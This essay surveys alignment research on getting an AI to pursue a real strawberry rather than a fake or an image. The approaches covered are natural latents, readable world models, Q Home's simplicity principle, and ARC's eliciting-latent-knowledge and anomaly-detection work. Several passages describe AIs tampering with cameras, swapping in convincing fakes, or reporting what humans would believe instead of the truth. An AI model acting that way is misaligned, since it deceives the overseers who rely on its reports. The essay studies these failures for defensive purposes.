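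*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives a reason to expect this much evidence in ordinary life. We can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark, genome and many other properties, so almost any broad selection of them will group the same animals together. Similarly, a plastic strawberry has the right shape and colour but differs from a real one in smell, juice, seeds and nearly everything else.

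A commenter objects that this is circular, because someone has to know what dogs are like before choosing fur and genomes as the properties to compare. The reply is that standard clustering algorithms handle a similar circularity well. They start from a rough grouping of the items, estimate what each group is like, reassign the items and repeat until the groups settle. The person replying concedes that the choice of properties is a separate matter, and relies on the groups staying the same across a wide range of choices. An AI that has seen strawberries only through a webcam doesn't have a wide range of properties to choose from, and its cluster of strawberries will include plastic ones.

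Even if an AI had enough evidence, its designers would have to choose among several natural latents. Another commenter points out that if "good" is a natural abstraction, so is "seems good but is actually bad", and designers would have to tell the two apart inside the model. The commenter suspects this will be easy for a concept like "diamond" and much harder for "human values". In the pedestal example, designers would have to distinguish the concept of the fruit from "looks like a strawberry to people", which an AI that deals with shoppers or photographers would have good reason to learn.

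The same essay partly answers the worry that labels can't single anything out. There are $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into dogs and non-dogs, yet people usually grasp what "dog" means after being shown one to five dogs. They must have narrowed the possibilities to a handful before hearing the word. If an AI does the same, labels are needed only to pick out one concept from a short list. But that list could well include whether the labeller believes there is a strawberry, which still fits her labels better than whether there is one. If the model can be read, a person could inspect the list and choose the concept directly instead of relying on the labels.

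### Why a world model might be readable

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis makes the most detailed argument that people could do this in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023). He imagines tools that can read and edit an AI's world model but nothing else, so the AI's plans, habits and goals would remain opaque. He argues that such tools would be enough to align the AI, mainly because they would solve the pointers problem. He also thinks they would be easier to build than any other tools that would be enough, because he expects the world model to be unusually orderly.

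Ruthenis expects a world model to be orderly because many other parts use it. Whenever two complex, specialised systems work together, he expects a channel to form between them with a stable format for the messages. A planner and a great many learned rules of behaviour use the world model, and any of these may need any concept. A rule such as "reach for a strawberry when one is near" stays simple only if the strawberry entry has the same form each time. If all the entries share a format, researchers who worked it out could read the entire model at once, instead of decoding it feature by feature. The rules don't need a shared format, so he expects their internals to be a mess.

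Ruthenis argues separately that the world model will be one module rather than many small ones. His example is an AI that plays chess and also argues with people. If the two activities never affect each other, it can keep an unconnected model for each. But if its opponent can argue with it during the game, a heated argument may explain the opponent's weak move, and the AI could start an argument to provoke one. What it knows about each activity then matters to the other. The further ahead and the more widely an AI plans, the more of these connections it needs, so he expects a capable AI to pool its knowledge where a central planner can reach all of it.

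Ruthenis also cites Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem as a reason to expect a world model. Roughly, the theorem is that an AI that performs a task as well as possible, using the smallest possible summary of its training data, must keep all the information that affects its decisions. But the AI can discard everything else. In Ruthenis's example, an AI that learns to drive needn't remember anything about planes overhead. Likewise, an AI whose decisions in training never depended on whether a strawberry was real would have no reason to store the difference.

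A commenter makes the related objection that, depending on how the AI was trained, its world model may contain several rough matches for one human concept and none for another. The commenter concludes that designers can't count on finding a good target inside an arbitrary finished AI. Ruthenis accepts that an AI learns only the abstractions it can use, but replies that the commenter's full claim amounts to rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Ruthenis's own argument assumes.

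Other commenters distinguish easy concepts from hard ones. One is very optimistic about finding objects such as chairs in a world model but very pessimistic about finding "human values". Another notes that even if the hypothesis is true, people could read only concepts that have a natural form, that the AI has learned faithfully and that people can understand. That commenter thinks trees and dogs are reasonably likely to meet all three conditions. Strawberries should be about as easy, although these comments bear more on telling strawberries from raspberries than on telling real strawberries from plastic ones.

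### From a readable model to a goal

Ruthenis sees several ways for designers to use the strawberry variable once they have found it. They could fine-tune the AI, measuring success by the variable instead of by a labeller's button, but any goals the AI had already formed could interfere. To avoid that, they could keep only the world model and train a new policy, the part that chooses actions, to raise the variable from the start.

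Designers could also write the planner by hand, as a search through the world model for actions that lead to a strawberry. Ruthenis thinks such a search might be fairly simple, since the model would supply the knowledge. He also thinks that writing it by hand would let designers build in precise safeguards. An extracted model would stop learning, but he expects designers could add a way to update it.

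All these methods will exploit errors in the variable. If the model classifies some arrangement of wax as a strawberry, and wax is easier to get than fruit, a policy trained to raise the variable will be rewarded for making wax arrangements. People might notice the error by reading the model, but only if they thought to check how it classifies wax.

In 2022 Wentworth proposed a more direct method, *retargeting the search*. It assumes that training produces an AI with a general-purpose search process, which takes a target and returns a plan for reaching it. Designers would find that process, find the concept they want, and set it as the search's target. Ruthenis notes that a readable world model would supply that concept. Even with such a model, the method wouldn't work on an AI that gets strawberries through hundreds of separate habits, because there would be no single place to insert a new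 target.

In 2023 Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, proposed a plan that needs no separate search process. It applies to an AI that learns both a world model and how to assign a value to each thought the model produces. Designers would find the activity that represents a chosen concept, human flourishing in Byrnes's plan, and set its value very high. The AI would then favour plans that involve the concept. Byrnes hopes only for "mediocre" alignment from this method.

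The pedestal plan would depend heavily on how designers located the activity. If they looked for the activity that appears when the AI reads the word "strawberry", they might also pick up its representations of strawberry pictures and strawberry flavouring, and the AI would come to value those too. Experimenters have tried redirecting small trained agents by changing their activations. This tests the last step of these plans more directly than it tests whether designers chose the right concept.

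### Is the knowledge in one place?

Ruthenis cites evidence that language models don't have the unified world model he expects. A technique called ROME changes individual facts stored in a language model. In one case it changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and the model then wrote about the tower as if it stood in Rome. But when the topic was Rome, the model didn't mention the tower, as it should if all its information about Rome were stored together. Similarly, changes to facts about cheese didn't carry over to particular kinds of cheese. If a model stores its knowledge of strawberries this way, a goal attached to one part of that knowledge could miss the rest.

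He offers three possible explanations. Researchers may not have found the unified model yet, it may appear only in more capable AIs, or nothing may push AIs to develop one. He is fairly sure the answer is a mixture of the first two. This answer may be right, but it means that negative results on existing models can hardly count against his view.

Ruthenis's last argument for a unified model comes from neuroscience. Global workspace theory holds that the brain consists of many specialised processors that work mostly in isolation, and that people become conscious of something when it enters a workspace that all the processors can access. He takes this as evidence that general reasoning requires pooling information in one place.

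In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported something similar in language models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. A language model processes text in successive layers, and their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model says now or later. For layer $\ell$, with activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at position $t$ in the text, they compute

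$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

as an average over a thousand prompts and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. The model's own output step then turns the result into a score for each item in its vocabulary. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, and not merely what it leads to in one context.

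The scores often pick out concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". Gurnee and colleagues call the set of these representations the J-space. When they suppressed it, models could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences but struggled with more complex reasoning. The J-space vectors also connect to the model's weights more widely than other representations do, which suggests that many of the model's circuits read from and write to them.

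This supports part of Ruthenis's argument, since he predicted a common format that many circuits use. It supports the rest less well, because the J-space has limited capacity, appears only in some of the layers, and leaves out most of the model's features. It seems to hold the information the model is currently using, whereas Ruthenis's argument requires all of the model's knowledge to be organised in one place. A model could store facts about the Eiffel Tower and facts about Rome separately and still copy whichever it retrieved into a shared workspace. The one-way edits are what we would expect from such a model.

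Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that language models have the whole architecture the theory ascribes to the brain. The models have no clearly separate processors, and information passes through the layers once instead of circulating. Two of the theory's developers, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), examined the work and say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing during their exchanges with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions.

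The lens is also limited as a way to find a strawberry because it identifies concepts by the words they lead to, and people use "strawberry" for the fruit, the flavour and a picture of the fruit. But the lens sometimes shows "fake" or "fictional" when a model detects that it is being tested. If the lens likewise showed both "strawberry" and "fake" when a model identified a strawberry as plastic, designers could define a goal that required the representation of "strawberry" and excluded that of "fake".

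They would also have to deal with concepts that are spread across many features. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) used known concepts to test methods for splitting a network's activations into features. Each feature typically responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Changing one feature often affected several concepts, even in idealised settings. A designer who attached value to the best strawberry feature might therefore miss much of the concept, and changing that feature might alter other concepts. Difficulties like these are one reason to build a readable world model from the start, an approach Ruthenis had turned to by 2025.

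### Whether separately trained models agree

Wentworth and Lorell think that, in practice, concepts already mostly converge by default. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain many features people can recognise, and that engineers can often graft parts of one network onto another or merge two networks. They also cite *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh and colleagues argued that different modern networks are converging on common internal representations.

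Huh and colleagues compared networks by checking whether they represent the same items as similar. Agreement on this is good evidence against the idea that every network divides up the world in its own alien way, but much weaker evidence that networks distinguish a strawberry from a good copy. Every network would probably represent a photograph of a real strawberry and one of a plastic strawberry as similar, so two networks could agree almost perfectly whether or not either had a separate variable for the real fruit. The networks also learn from similar collections of human text and pictures, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a learner with different senses would do.

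A reader commenting on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 essay, mentions studies in which dogs sorted objects more by size and texture than people do, while people relied more on shape. A learner like that might reject a smooth plastic strawberry that most people would accept from across a room. The essay itself criticizes work on natural latents for reusing a few examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and for paying too little attention to the difference between a category and an individual. The pedestal task requires both concepts, because the AI can start with any strawberry but must then keep track of the particular one it put there.

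*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), by the same author, adds that latents belong to an environment. Visitors from another planet might arrive without our concepts and learn them by looking around. Language models have mostly observed human writing, where real and plastic strawberries are easy to tell apart because people write about eating real strawberries and dusting plastic ones. A robot judging the object on the pedestal has no such description and must work out which kind it is from its cameras and other sensors.

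## The view that the world model should be built to be readable

Designers who doubt they can find a finished network's representation of a strawberry could decide beforehand what kinds of variables its world model may contain. Two LessWrong writers proposed ways to do this in 2025. Q Home would build the model from variables that people find easy to handle. Thane Ruthenis, who had earlier hoped to read the models that ordinary training produces, would use an algorithm to compress data into code people can read.

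### Variables that people can handle

*A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (Q Home, 2025) argues that people by default care only about variables they could, in principle, easily understand or affect. The laws of physics may be arbitrarily complicated, but the things people value can't behave in arbitrarily complicated ways, because nobody could have come to value something they had no way to consider. Cave people could control how many stone knives they had without knowing anything about quantum waves, so a knife counts as easy to understand or affect, whatever it is made of.

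If this is right, designers don't have to know what the universe is made of, or assume that other minds share our concepts. They need a measure of how easily people can handle a variable, and Q Home thinks a few simple properties can provide it. For example, a green ball in someone's field of view is easy to follow if it moves slowly and without jumps, turns smoothly, and doesn't have countless parts. Designers would score every variable this way, including those that nobody observes directly. They would also rank actions by the same properties, and count a variable as easy to affect if simple actions change it.

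For diamonds, the measure ranks images of diamonds and the clouds of atoms we call diamonds highest. Individual atoms rank lower because they are so small, and the photons that bounce off a diamond rank lower still because they are so fast. Quantum entanglements between the diamond's atoms and other objects rank last. This partially answers Arbital's worry that a goal about diamonds would no longer refer to anything if the AI's theory of physics changed. The goal should move to whatever in the new theory behaves like the thing people used to handle.

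But the ranking places the image and the object next to each other, so it can't be used to distinguish a strawberry from a picture of one. Q Home relies on building a sequence of models to make that distinction.

### From the image to the fruit

Designers would first search for a world model made only of the easiest variables. They would then search for one that uses slightly harder variables and predicts better, and so on. Harder variables can predict more because their behavior is less restricted. Each model should differ only a little from the one before it, so that people can follow the changes. Whatever the last model can't describe counts as noise, which the AI has to predict but people don't need to understand.

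For the strawberry on the pedestal, the first model might contain only a red patch that moves smoothly across the webcam image. It couldn't explain why the patch comes back unchanged after a hand passes in front of it. A later model could explain this by adding an object that has much the same shape and movement as the patch and stays in place while the hand hides it. Q Home says people care about "real strawberries" because the concept resembles "sensory information about strawberries". Designers would therefore look in the later model for the variable that most resembles the red patch and also causes it.

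Q Home hasn't yet turned this into mathematics. One commenter suggested using the Kolmogorov structure function, a tool from information theory that describes a piece of data by giving a simple set that contains it and then its place in that set. Q Home replied that this could sort videos of dogs into sets but wouldn't find the dog. If a program describing one of those sets simulated atoms, the dog would be a stable cloud of them, and the function wouldn't identify that cloud. Q Home would instead allow only programs whose internal structure resembles simple patterns in the sensory data, which should make the dog easy to find.

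Resemblance is a problem because "thing that looks like a strawberry" resembles the images more closely than "strawberry" does. A plastic strawberry has the same shape as a real one, moves just as smoothly, has no more parts, and also causes the red patch. Q Home's search would probably get from the picture to a solid object on the pedestal, which is progress, but there is no obvious reason it would select fruit rather than plastic.

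### Two counters for the same lives

Q Home compares the search to a way of cheating at video games. A player who wants unlimited lives runs a memory scanner, a program that lists every variable the game is storing. Each time the player loses a life, they discard every variable that didn't decrease. When they gain a life, they discard every variable that didn't increase, and when the number of lives stays the same for a while, they discard every variable that changed. Eventually only a few variables are left, often including both the actual number of lives and the number displayed on the screen.

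In terms of the strawberry problem, the true count corresponds to the real strawberry and the displayed count to the picture. Further rounds of filtering can't separate the two counts, because they agree throughout ordinary play. If the player relies on the screen to know when a life is gone, the displayed count has an advantage, because it will match the player's records when the screen is wrong.

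To tell the counters apart, the player has to change only one of them. Suppose the player has three lives left and writes 9 into one of the counters. The result depends on how the programmers wrote the display. The game might copy the true count to the screen many times a second, or it might keep a separate tally for the screen and reduce it by one at each death.

| Change | If the screen copies the true count | If the screen has its own tally |
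|---|---|---|
| Write 9 into the true count | Screen shows 9; game ends after 9 deaths | Screen still shows 3; game ends after 9 deaths |
| Write 9 into the displayed count | Screen goes back to 3; game ends after 3 deaths | Screen shows 9; game ends after 3 deaths |

If the screen has its own tally, a player who judges by the screen will pick the wrong counter. The number of deaths before the game ends identifies the right counter whether or not the screen has its own tally. A player can therefore test a candidate by changing it alone and watching an outcome that depends on the true count and not on the display.

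To test whether a variable in the AI's world model stands for the strawberry, designers could change that variable and see how the model's predictions change. They might switch it on while the model represents the camera lens as covered, then check what the model predicts will be on the pedestal in two weeks. If the variable stands for the fruit, the model should predict mould. If it stands for anything that looks like a strawberry, the model should be less sure of mould, and if it stands only for the image, the model should predict an empty pedestal. The designers would have to set the variable directly instead of presenting the change to the model as an observation. Given an image of a strawberry, the model will reasonably infer a strawberry, so the variables for the image and the fruit would switch on together.

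The player's job is easier in two ways. Writing to a game's memory changes the game itself, but designers who write to a world model change only its predictions. Their test can show what a variable stands for in the model, but not whether the model recognises strawberries correctly. The player also knows that running out of lives is the outcome that matters, while designers have to think of an outcome, such as mould, that distinguishes the fruit from each look-alike.

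A player who doesn't care which counter is which can write to both. Similarly, designers could give the AI a goal that requires every surviving candidate variable to be on. A photograph over an empty pedestal would then not meet the goal, as long as the variable for the fruit had survived the filtering.

### Objections to Q Home's principle

Q Home also wants to restrict how an AI pursues its goal. In one example, a robot has to pile up stones while cameras record it. It could hack the cameras to show a pile that isn't there, but hacking involves variables that are much harder to handle than stones. A robot that acts only through variables that are easy to handle would have to move the stones. If somebody else hacked the cameras, collecting stones would stop affecting the robot's score, and the robot could notice and report this.

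This rule would stop an AI from rewriting the webcam's software but not from holding up a photograph, because a photograph on a card is a slow, solid object with few parts, and people understand it as easily as they understand fruit.

A commenter raised a related problem with Q Home's example of making cars pink. In the example, the AI is allowed to use paint but not to arrange water droplets in the air to create an illusion of pink, because individual droplets are harder to handle than spots of paint. The commenter pointed out that pink paint is itself sophisticated. They argued that an AI with no technology could probably learn to manipulate people before it could rebuild the paint industry, and that it would switch to holograms once they became cheap. They also doubted that people and AIs share one scale of simplicity. Q Home replied that ease of understanding and resource use are separate,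 so if paint is easier to understand but takes more resources, people can let the AI use them. Q Home added that designers would set the scale themselves, starting from properties that are definitely easy for people and relaxing them gradually.

Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, objected that under an earlier version of the idea, an AI looking for things with the specified properties might find them in atoms, quantum fields or individual cells. He thought the plan left too much work to the people who write the properties, and that an AI couldn't assign the properties as people would want without communicating with people. Q Home's ranking does deal with atoms, which score badly because they are so small. But Q Home replied directly to Steiner by assuming an interpretable model in which the difference between real strawberries and pictures of them is easy to define. This assumes most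 of what the pedestal task needs, so it isn't an argument that the plan would work.

TsviBT, who writes about the theory of agency, denies that people care only about what they can comprehend, because part of the point of friendship is that a friend's mind can always surprise you, and fun depends on things you don't yet understand. Q Home replied that people can care about comprehensible properties of incomprehensible things. For example, someone who can't follow the numbers from a game's random-number generator can still want it to keep working as it does. This seems right for simple goals, such as putting a strawberry on a pedestal.

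TsviBT's other objection is more serious for the strawberry problem. Designers would have to know which concepts an AI's plans depend on, and a concept they have forbidden can return in another form. Arbital warned that the labeller's belief might return this way. Q Home replies that the AI, unlike an ordinary trained network, would have to form all its concepts in a special language that lets designers measure how complex each one is, so an elaborate substitute would stand out.

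TsviBT then asked how a simple AI could judge the plans of a more complex one that knows things people don't, and suspected that making this possible was almost the whole alignment problem again. Q Home agreed that defining such a language more or less restates the problem, but thinks the measure of ease supplies its core principle. For example, a simple AI might care about a diamond as a basic object, while a more complex AI models the world as clouds of atoms. If an automatic search can match the diamond to the right cloud, the simple AI can tell which of the other's plans would preserve the diamond. The argument depends on that search, which nobody has built.

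A commenter named David offered delicious food as a counterexample, since people improved their cooking for thousands of years without understanding the chemistry of food or the workings of the brain. Q Home replied that "easy to comprehend" means that a thing usually behaves simply, not that people know why it does. David's deeper worry was that judging the foods we can reach tells us little about those we can't, so simple extrapolations will fail as an AI moves further from familiar cases. Q Home answered that the proposal is meant to keep an AI with a limited task from disturbing human values by accident, not to teach it those values in detail.

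### A world model written as code

In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes building a powerful world model with no goals or planner attached. The model would be written in a symbolic language, and he compares reading it to learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together. Designers could then look up the model's concept of a strawberry much as a programmer looks up a function.

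Ruthenis's main idea is to use compression, with an algorithm that would look for the shortest description that reproduces a large and varied body of data exactly. To avoid repetition, such a description should state only once what many observations have in common, and Ruthenis expects these shared elements to be concepts such as "strawberry". To keep the result readable, the algorithm would measure the description's length in a language that people already understand, such as Python.

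An example with invented numbers shows when this would produce a variable for real strawberries. Suppose one in ten of the strawberry-like objects in the data is plastic, and five later observations of each object, such as its smell and whether it goes mouldy, all reveal which kind it is. Recording the five observations separately takes 0.47 bits each, or 2.35 bits per object. Recording once whether the object is real takes 0.47 bits and makes all five predictable. Over 1,000 objects this saves about 1,880 bits, so the variable is worth having if its definition takes fewer bits than that. Over 100 objects it saves only 188 bits. If the data come entirely from a webcam on which plastic and real strawberries look the same, the variable saves nothing, so there is no reason for the algorithm to create it.

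If Python turns out to be a poor language for describing the world, Ruthenis expects the algorithm to define a better one through a chain of short steps from Python, because a short chain adds the least to the description's length. A person could follow the chain from either end. An unreadable neural network should make the description too long, since each of its numbers adds to the length. A strawberry detector with a million 16-bit numbers would add 16 million bits. This argument works only if the world can be described much more briefly using concepts that build on one another, as Ruthenis believes.

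Ruthenis offers human thought as evidence. People understand the body through its organs and the organs through their cells, and each step is small enough to hold in mind. A commenter objected that people can't read most of their own world model, since they speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Ruthenis replied that everything a person consciously knows is readable in the sense he needs. But the objection matters for strawberries, because people can retrieve the concept easily but can't say exactly how they get from a pattern of light to "that's a strawberry", and the AI's designers need that connection as well as the concept.

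### Finding the strawberry in the code

Ruthenis plans to define mathematically what a well-structured world model is, find an algorithm that produces one from data, build in safety guarantees, make the algorithm efficient enough to run, and then write the code. He thinks the definition is probably the hardest part. So far he has worked mostly on how the algorithm would learn its concepts.

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* describes how to learn a hierarchy of concepts from a fixed set of low-level variables. For every group of variables, the algorithm moves whatever they all share into a new, higher-level variable, then removes anything that another variable already covers. Ruthenis's example is a photograph of some dogs, a sculpture of a dog and some other sculptures. The hierarchy has one variable for dogs and another for sculptures, and the dog sculpture falls under both.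 A plastic strawberry would likewise fall under both "strawberries" and "plastic objects", so it would satisfy a goal that referred only to "strawberries".

Ruthenis discusses this kind of case using the example of a dog. If you already know that something is an ordinary animal, its skull or its DNA is enough to tell you that it is a dog. But if it might be a statue, having a dog's head is little evidence, and the concept "dog" becomes an almost complete list of a dog's properties. Designers of the pedestal task would therefore have to combine "strawberry" with something like "ordinary fruit". A readable hierarchy would help them see, before they set the goal, that plastic copies fell under "strawberries".

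The method has some large gaps. Some information exists only in combinations of variables. For example, you can't tell whether two random bits differ by looking at only one of them. Adding a variable for whether they differ lengthens the description from two bits to three, which is awkward for a method that looks for the shortest description. The algorithm also examines every possible group of variables. An image of only 100 pixels has about $10^{30}$ groups, so a practical version would need some way to guess which ones matter.

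The fixed set of variables is another simplification, because a webcam's pixels show different objects at different times. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* calls the missing ability "truesight". An AI with truesight would recognise the same thing through its eyes, in a video or in a news article. It would transform the data in different ways until a concept it already knew made the data simple. Ruthenis hasn't formalised this. In the pedestal example, the AI would also have to work out which strawberry each piece of evidence concerns. A photograph is evidence of a strawberry that was in front of another camera at another time, so the variable has to include place and time.

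Truesight needs a library of known concepts, but those concepts can only be learned from data that truesight has already sorted. Ruthenis treats resolving this circular dependency as a third problem, and in September 2025 he had only preliminary ideas for it.

### Whether anyone could build it

A commenter who works on related theory thinks the agenda needs a major revolution in program induction (generating programs automatically from data), or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis replied that a problem can look impossibly hard from the wrong field, just as travelling at 120 km/h would have seemed to require a revolution in horse breeding before the car was invented. He intends to use different tools, including the work on natural abstractions.

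The commenter replied that program induction has used neural networks and hierarchical concepts for years, and asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithm. Ruthenis said he would reply privately, so he has not answered the question in public.

Research gives some support to the commenter's caution. In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) discuss agents that plan with theories, which are structured models of cause and effect. They say existing systems of this kind offer compelling explanations of how people learn video games, but the languages for writing the theories are too restrictive. A webcam's view of a room is much harder to describe than a video game.

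Byrnes doubts that compression alone can produce a good world model, because there are endless things to find out about the world. Someone interested in wrinkled shirts, for example, could look for theorems in the wrinkles, or test whether the wrinkles in a wool shirt depend on what the sheep ate. Byrnes thinks that only an agent that wants something will know which facts are worth pursuing. Ruthenis would instead control which facts the model learns by choosing its data, and would let human operators combine the model's concepts when they need new ones. Whoever assembles the data would then have to include the evidence that distinguishes a real strawberry on the pedestal from a plastic one.

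Choosing the data could also help keep a goal from attaching to the labeller's belief instead of the real strawberry. Some commenters worry that a model detailed enough to include people might contain simulated agents that try to escape, and Ruthenis suggests leaving agents out of the data where possible. A model built from data without people would have no variable for the labeller's belief, but it also couldn't explain why anyone makes plastic strawberries.

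There was little public sign of progress by the spring of 2026. On 28 March, the newest post on Ruthenis's LessWrong page was still the fourth part of the series, from 26 September 2025, and he was looking for more funders. This is weak evidence of failure, because his optimistic estimate for the work was three to five years, and he doesn't want to publish detailed compression algorithms that others could use to build more capable AIs.

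### Writing the variable by hand

Designers could avoid the search by writing the variable themselves. Guaranteed Safe AI, a framework that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, allows this. Its verifier checks an AI's proposed behaviour against a world model and a specification of what counts as safe. People can write the world model, or have AI systems help write it and then check the result. Someone could declare a variable called "strawberry on the pedestal", whereas Q Home and Ruthenis would have to find it in what an algorithm produced.

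The designers would still have to connect the variable to the webcam by stating how likely each state of the pedestal is to produce each image. Suppose again that one strawberry-like object in ten is plastic and that the plastic ones look the same as real ones on the webcam. If the designers list plastic strawberries as a possibility, the model will assign a 90% probability to a real strawberry when the webcam shows something that looks like one, and the AI will have a reason to check further. If they list only "strawberry" and "empty", the model will assign a real strawberry a probability of almost 100% given the same image. The verifier could then correctly prove that a plan succeeds in the model, even though the plan puts a plastic strawberry on the pedestal.

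## The view that the object can be found as the reason the sensors agree

The proposals so far need somebody to find or write the variable that stands for the strawberry. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid this by having people point only to a pattern in the sensor readings, while an algorithm searches the AI's world model for whatever produces that pattern. ARC came to this idea while working on how to get truthful answers from an AI that represents more than people can see.

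### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, and some of these produce a perfect video by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

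To predict the video correctly after a swap, the predictor must somehow represent the swap. The model therefore already contains the information that people lack, and *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training it to report that information. An obvious method is to add a "reporter", a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder cases.

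Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both pass this training. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the direct translator searches those records for the diamond and reports whether it is in the vault or in a robber's bag. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and reports what a person who saw them would believe.

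On the strawberry pedestal, the two reporters would differ only when a fake is good enough to fool people:

| What is on the pedestal | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A real strawberry | "Strawberry" | "Strawberry" |
| Nothing, with a photograph held clumsily to the lens | "No strawberry" | "No strawberry" |
| A plastic copy that nobody can tell from fruit | "No strawberry" | "Strawberry" |

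People can't reliably label the plastic copy, so training data they can check contains only cases like the top two. Arbital's argument about labels relied on the labeller making mistakes, but here the labels don't favour the direct translator even if the labeller makes none.

### Why better data doesn't settle it

Christiano and colleagues tried to break the tie with richer data. After each proposal, they looked for a bad reporter that would still pass.

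The first strategy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong, while one that checks for all 100 flaws gets it right using only human concepts. That second reporter would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

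AI assistants could teach people such facts. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary training may discover some facts with much less computation than explaining them would take, so the predictor could still use facts that people haven't learned. They then consider having people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might have no entry for "diamond", and then people couldn't use it to label diamonds, which is Arbital's ontology identification problem again.

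These counterexamples show only that training could produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They reject any method if they can describe a plausible way it would fail, because they fear a method that works on human-level AI might stop working soon afterwards. Someone who cares only about the next few years of AI could reasonably accept a lower standard.

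### How to find a glider without knowing what it is

The 2021 report's leading candidate for a solution was to examine why observations are consistent with one another, and within about a year ARC was working almost entirely on that approach. ARC illustrates it with the game of life, an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to fixed rules. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears after four steps in empty space, one cell to the right and one cell down.

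ARC imagines scientists who can't see the grid. They have two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each reports whether its cell is alive. A glider that passes through A reaches B 100 steps later, but the scientists notice only that B often fires 100 steps after A. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps, so if the two were unrelated, this pairing would occur on 0.0001% of steps. It actually occurs on 0.01%, a hundred times as often.

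The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings. Suppose the model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, runs the rules for 1,000 steps and outputs what the sensors would report. It produces the pairing about as often as the real grid does, so something inside the model must cause the pairing.

To find out why A and B occur together, ARC would look for an argument that predicts, from the model's workings, how often they do. A very simple argument treats every cell as independent of the others. It predicts that the share of live cells falls from 10% to 5% after one step and to about 0.75% after two. It also treats A and B as unrelated, so it predicts far too few pairings.

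The argument improves if it includes a particular chain of events. The starting grid has about a 0.004% chance per cell of containing a glider's five cells. The cells ahead of them are probably empty, in which case the rules carry the glider through A and then, 100 steps later, through B. Including this chain raises the predicted rate to about 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate for unrelated sensors and 40% of the true rate. A more careful argument would also count gliders that form later.

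The scientists only have to specify a pattern in the readings, without describing a glider. The argument that explains the pattern has to involve the glider, so it also provides a way to detect one. It depends on two conditions, that the five cells appear and that nothing gets in their way. When B next fires 100 steps after A, a program can check whether both conditions held in the model. It attributes the pairing to a glider if they did, and to coincidence or some other cause if they didn't. People don't need to understand the conditions for this to work, which would matter in a network with trillions of parameters.

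The example makes the search look easier than it is, because ARC's researchers wrote the argument themselves and already knew about gliders.

### From gliders to strawberries

A strawberry's shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour go together, and this is the pattern to explain. One world model might treat strawberries as basic objects, while another might contain only atoms, with the berries resembling one another because they grew from seeds with similar genes. ARC would accept either, since it wants whatever in the model gives rise to the correlation. This would avoid the difficulty with Arbital's diamond maximizer, whose designers had to write its goal in terms of one particular theory of matter.

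To extend this approach from the grid to a real world model, researchers would need a definition of "explanation" that works for a large, messy network, an algorithm that finds explanations, and a way to check whether an explanation covers a particular case. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes the search for explanations as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to expect it to be feasible. The observations would also have to be demanding enough that very few fakes satisfied them in training.

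ARC works out what would count as a strawberry under such a definition if an explanation had to cover 99.9999% of the correlation in training. An imitation made in a laboratory to look and taste right wouldn't count, because an explanation can reach 99.9999% without including the fact that people sometimes make imitations. For the same reason, neither an atom-for-atom replica nor fruit grown from DNA synthesised to match a strawberry's would count. A strawberry that a robot picks from a field should count.

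The post's author decided that rejecting perfect replicas was exactly right, though it had looked like a bug at first. If a person asks an AI to move them across a room, the AI shouldn't kill them and assemble a copy on the other side. The rule seems too strict for fruit, since someone who wants to eat a strawberry has little reason to care where its DNA came from. But rejecting some good strawberries does less harm than accepting convincing fakes.

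### Flagging an unusual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* applies this idea as a safety check. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes how designers would collect cases in which the object appears on camera and really is there, find the explanation for its appearance, and flag any new case in which the object appears for a different reason. Because this method looks for unusual processing inside the model rather than unusual inputs, as ordinary anomaly detection does, it could accept a strange-looking scene that the model processes normally.

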